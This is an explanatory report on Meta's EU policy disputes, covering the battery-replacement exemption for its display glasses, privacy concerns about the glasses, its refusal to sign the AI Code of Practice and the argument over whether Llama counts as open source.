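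Meta had given a different reason for that delay. In January 2026 it paused plans to launch the display model in Britain, France, Italy and Canada, citing "unprecedented demand and limited inventory" in *CES 2026* (2026). Two of those four countries are outside the EU, so the EU's battery rule can hardly have been the main cause. The day after the symposium, a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Meta’s new display glasses withheld from EU over battery rules, supply shortages* (2026), quoted an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter as saying that short supply and EU rules on batteries and AI features were all holding up the launch. Meta was seeking an exemption.

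Others at Meta had been blaming European rules for some time. In February 2025 Chris Yiu, another Meta policy director, told an event in Stockholm that strict regulation had slowed the arrival of the Ray-Ban AI glasses, according to Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.

Reinisch still had a reasonable point. Companies design hardware long before they sell it, and Meta would not want to launch glasses in 2026 that it had to redesign by February 2027. Whitfield (2026), in *The EU Just Waived Its Battery Rules for Smart Glasses*, explains that the battery is a thin strip inside an arm a few millimetres thick, that a hatch the wearer could open would add weight and size, and that someone changing the battery at home might puncture it.

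The Commission came to accept most of this. On 14 July 2026 it adopted an act that adds some wearable devices to the products whose batteries must be replaceable by professionals but not necessarily by users. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 14.7.2026* (2026) names smart glasses among its examples of wearables but does not exempt all of them. A device qualifies only if opening it would put its safety, durability or water resistance at risk, and if it is too small for users to handle the battery safely or depends on a compact, sealed case. The exemption also applies only where the safety of the user and the device requires it. Independent repairers must still be able to change the battery, so the glasses do not become disposable.

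The Commission was already well into preparing the change before Reinisch publicly asked for it at the symposium. It had asked companies to propose exemptions between February and April 2025, and had consulted national and other experts on a draft in December 2025 and February 2026. American pressure was also public. Puzder called the battery rules "so broad and so restrictive" that they kept a jointly developed product off the market, according to UC Today's *EU Exempts Smart Glasses from Battery Rules in Win for Meta* (2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that it "has not given in to anyone's pressure" and that several parties had raised the issue. Neither account mentions Reinisch, so they do not show whether his speech had any effect.

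BEUC, the European consumer organisation, opposed the change. Its head of digital policy told journalists that exemptions should be "genuine exceptions based on clear technical and safety evidence, not industry pressure". Whitfield worries most about the precedent, because exempting products with sealed cases gives companies a reason to seal their products. The act's conditions should limit this if the authorities check that companies meet them.

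The Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. Whitfield expected the act to take effect in late November or early December, but as of early December 2026 there was no confirmation that it had. Meta launched its display glasses in the EU without waiting for the act. Heaney (2026), in *Meta Ray-Ban Display Gets New Features, Online Ordering & International Launch*, reported in September that they would reach France, Italy and Germany the following month, and on 13 October Schwuchow (2026), in *Preis steht*, reported their arrival in Germany. The battery rule had not yet applied to anyone. The Commission's decision in July may have made Meta more willing to launch, though increased supply would also explain the launch.

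The glasses matter a great deal to both companies. UC Today reports that EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, and that more than half of its sales points in Europe, the Middle East and Africa did not yet stock them. Meta also has a sovereignty problem of its own, because its apps run on phones whose software belongs to Apple and Google. A successful device of its own would make it less dependent on them.

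The battery was also the easiest part of the glasses to defend. In 2021 Irish and Italian privacy regulators asked whether bystanders could tell they were being filmed. In 2026 Swedish newspapers reported that subcontractors in Kenya had reviewed footage from the glasses to label it for AI training, including footage of bathroom visits and of bank details. Meta says that a light comes on during recording, that the glasses detect attempts to cover it, and that recordings stay on the device unless the user shares them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, ordered a report on smart glasses. Reinisch said Europe was good at making products that people trust, but he did not mention these concerns, which bear more directly on trust than the battery does.

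### The Code of Practice and open models

Reinisch does not seem to have made any public statement on the AI Act, the Code of Practice or open-weight models. At the Euronews debate, the speaker from GSK, rather than Reinisch, brought up the AI Act.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, set out the company's position. At a Meta event in Brussels in February 2025, he called the EU's draft AI Code of Practice "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of "unnecessary hurdles" for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). On 18 July 2025, after the Commission published the final text, he announced that Meta would not sign. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports his view that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included "measures which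 go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". PYMNTS's *Meta Rejects European Commission’s AI Code of Practice, Citing ‘Overreach’* adds that he expected it to "throttle" frontier models in Europe and hurt the European companies that build on them. He pointed to a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to halt the Act.

The Code is voluntary, so Meta broke no rule by refusing to sign it. The refusal also changed little about Meta's legal duties, because the AI Act binds the company either way and the Code is only one means of showing compliance. Google's policy chief, Kent Walker, had also criticised the draft, calling it a "step in the wrong direction", but Google signed the final version. Its decision makes it hard to believe that a large developer could not operate under the Code, though it does not prove Kaplan wrong about the details.

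A separate dispute over whether Meta's models are open complicated his case for open models. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, meaning that people can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own computers, but Meta also calls them open source. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission on 10 April 2025 to object to that label. Birgit Sippel, a Social Democrat, and Markéta Gregorová, a Green, led the group, according to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge strict definition of open source AI*.

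The letter is available from the Open Source Initiative (2025), which maintains the standard definition of open source. In it, the members complained that Llama's licence banned using the model to train other AI systems and required anyone who built a very successful product on it to negotiate a special licence. They said Llama was therefore free and open only "until a business wants to compete with them". They also objected that companies like Meta withhold some of the code and information about the training data. The complaint about training other systems was probably out of date, since Meta had loosened that part of the licence with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but the largest users still needed a special licence.

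The open-source label has legal consequences. *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* (Willison, 2025) discusses a theory that Meta insists on the term because the AI Act has special rules for open-source models and does not require them to meet the standard definition. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Commission guidelines from July 2025 exempt some open-source models from part of the Act's requirements. But the guidelines do not accept licences whose restrictions depend on the number of users, which would seem to exclude Llama and support the members of parliament on the legal question.

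Openness has benefits even without the label. A European company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, adapt it and keep using it if the developer changes its mind, which gives the company some of the control that supporters of digital sovereignty want. Reinisch had a strong argument here to use in Brussels, and it is a little surprising that he did not. One possible reason is that Meta had become less committed to openness. Less than two weeks after Kaplan refused the Code, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it released openly, so Llama's licence may be a poor guide to how Meta releases its newer models.
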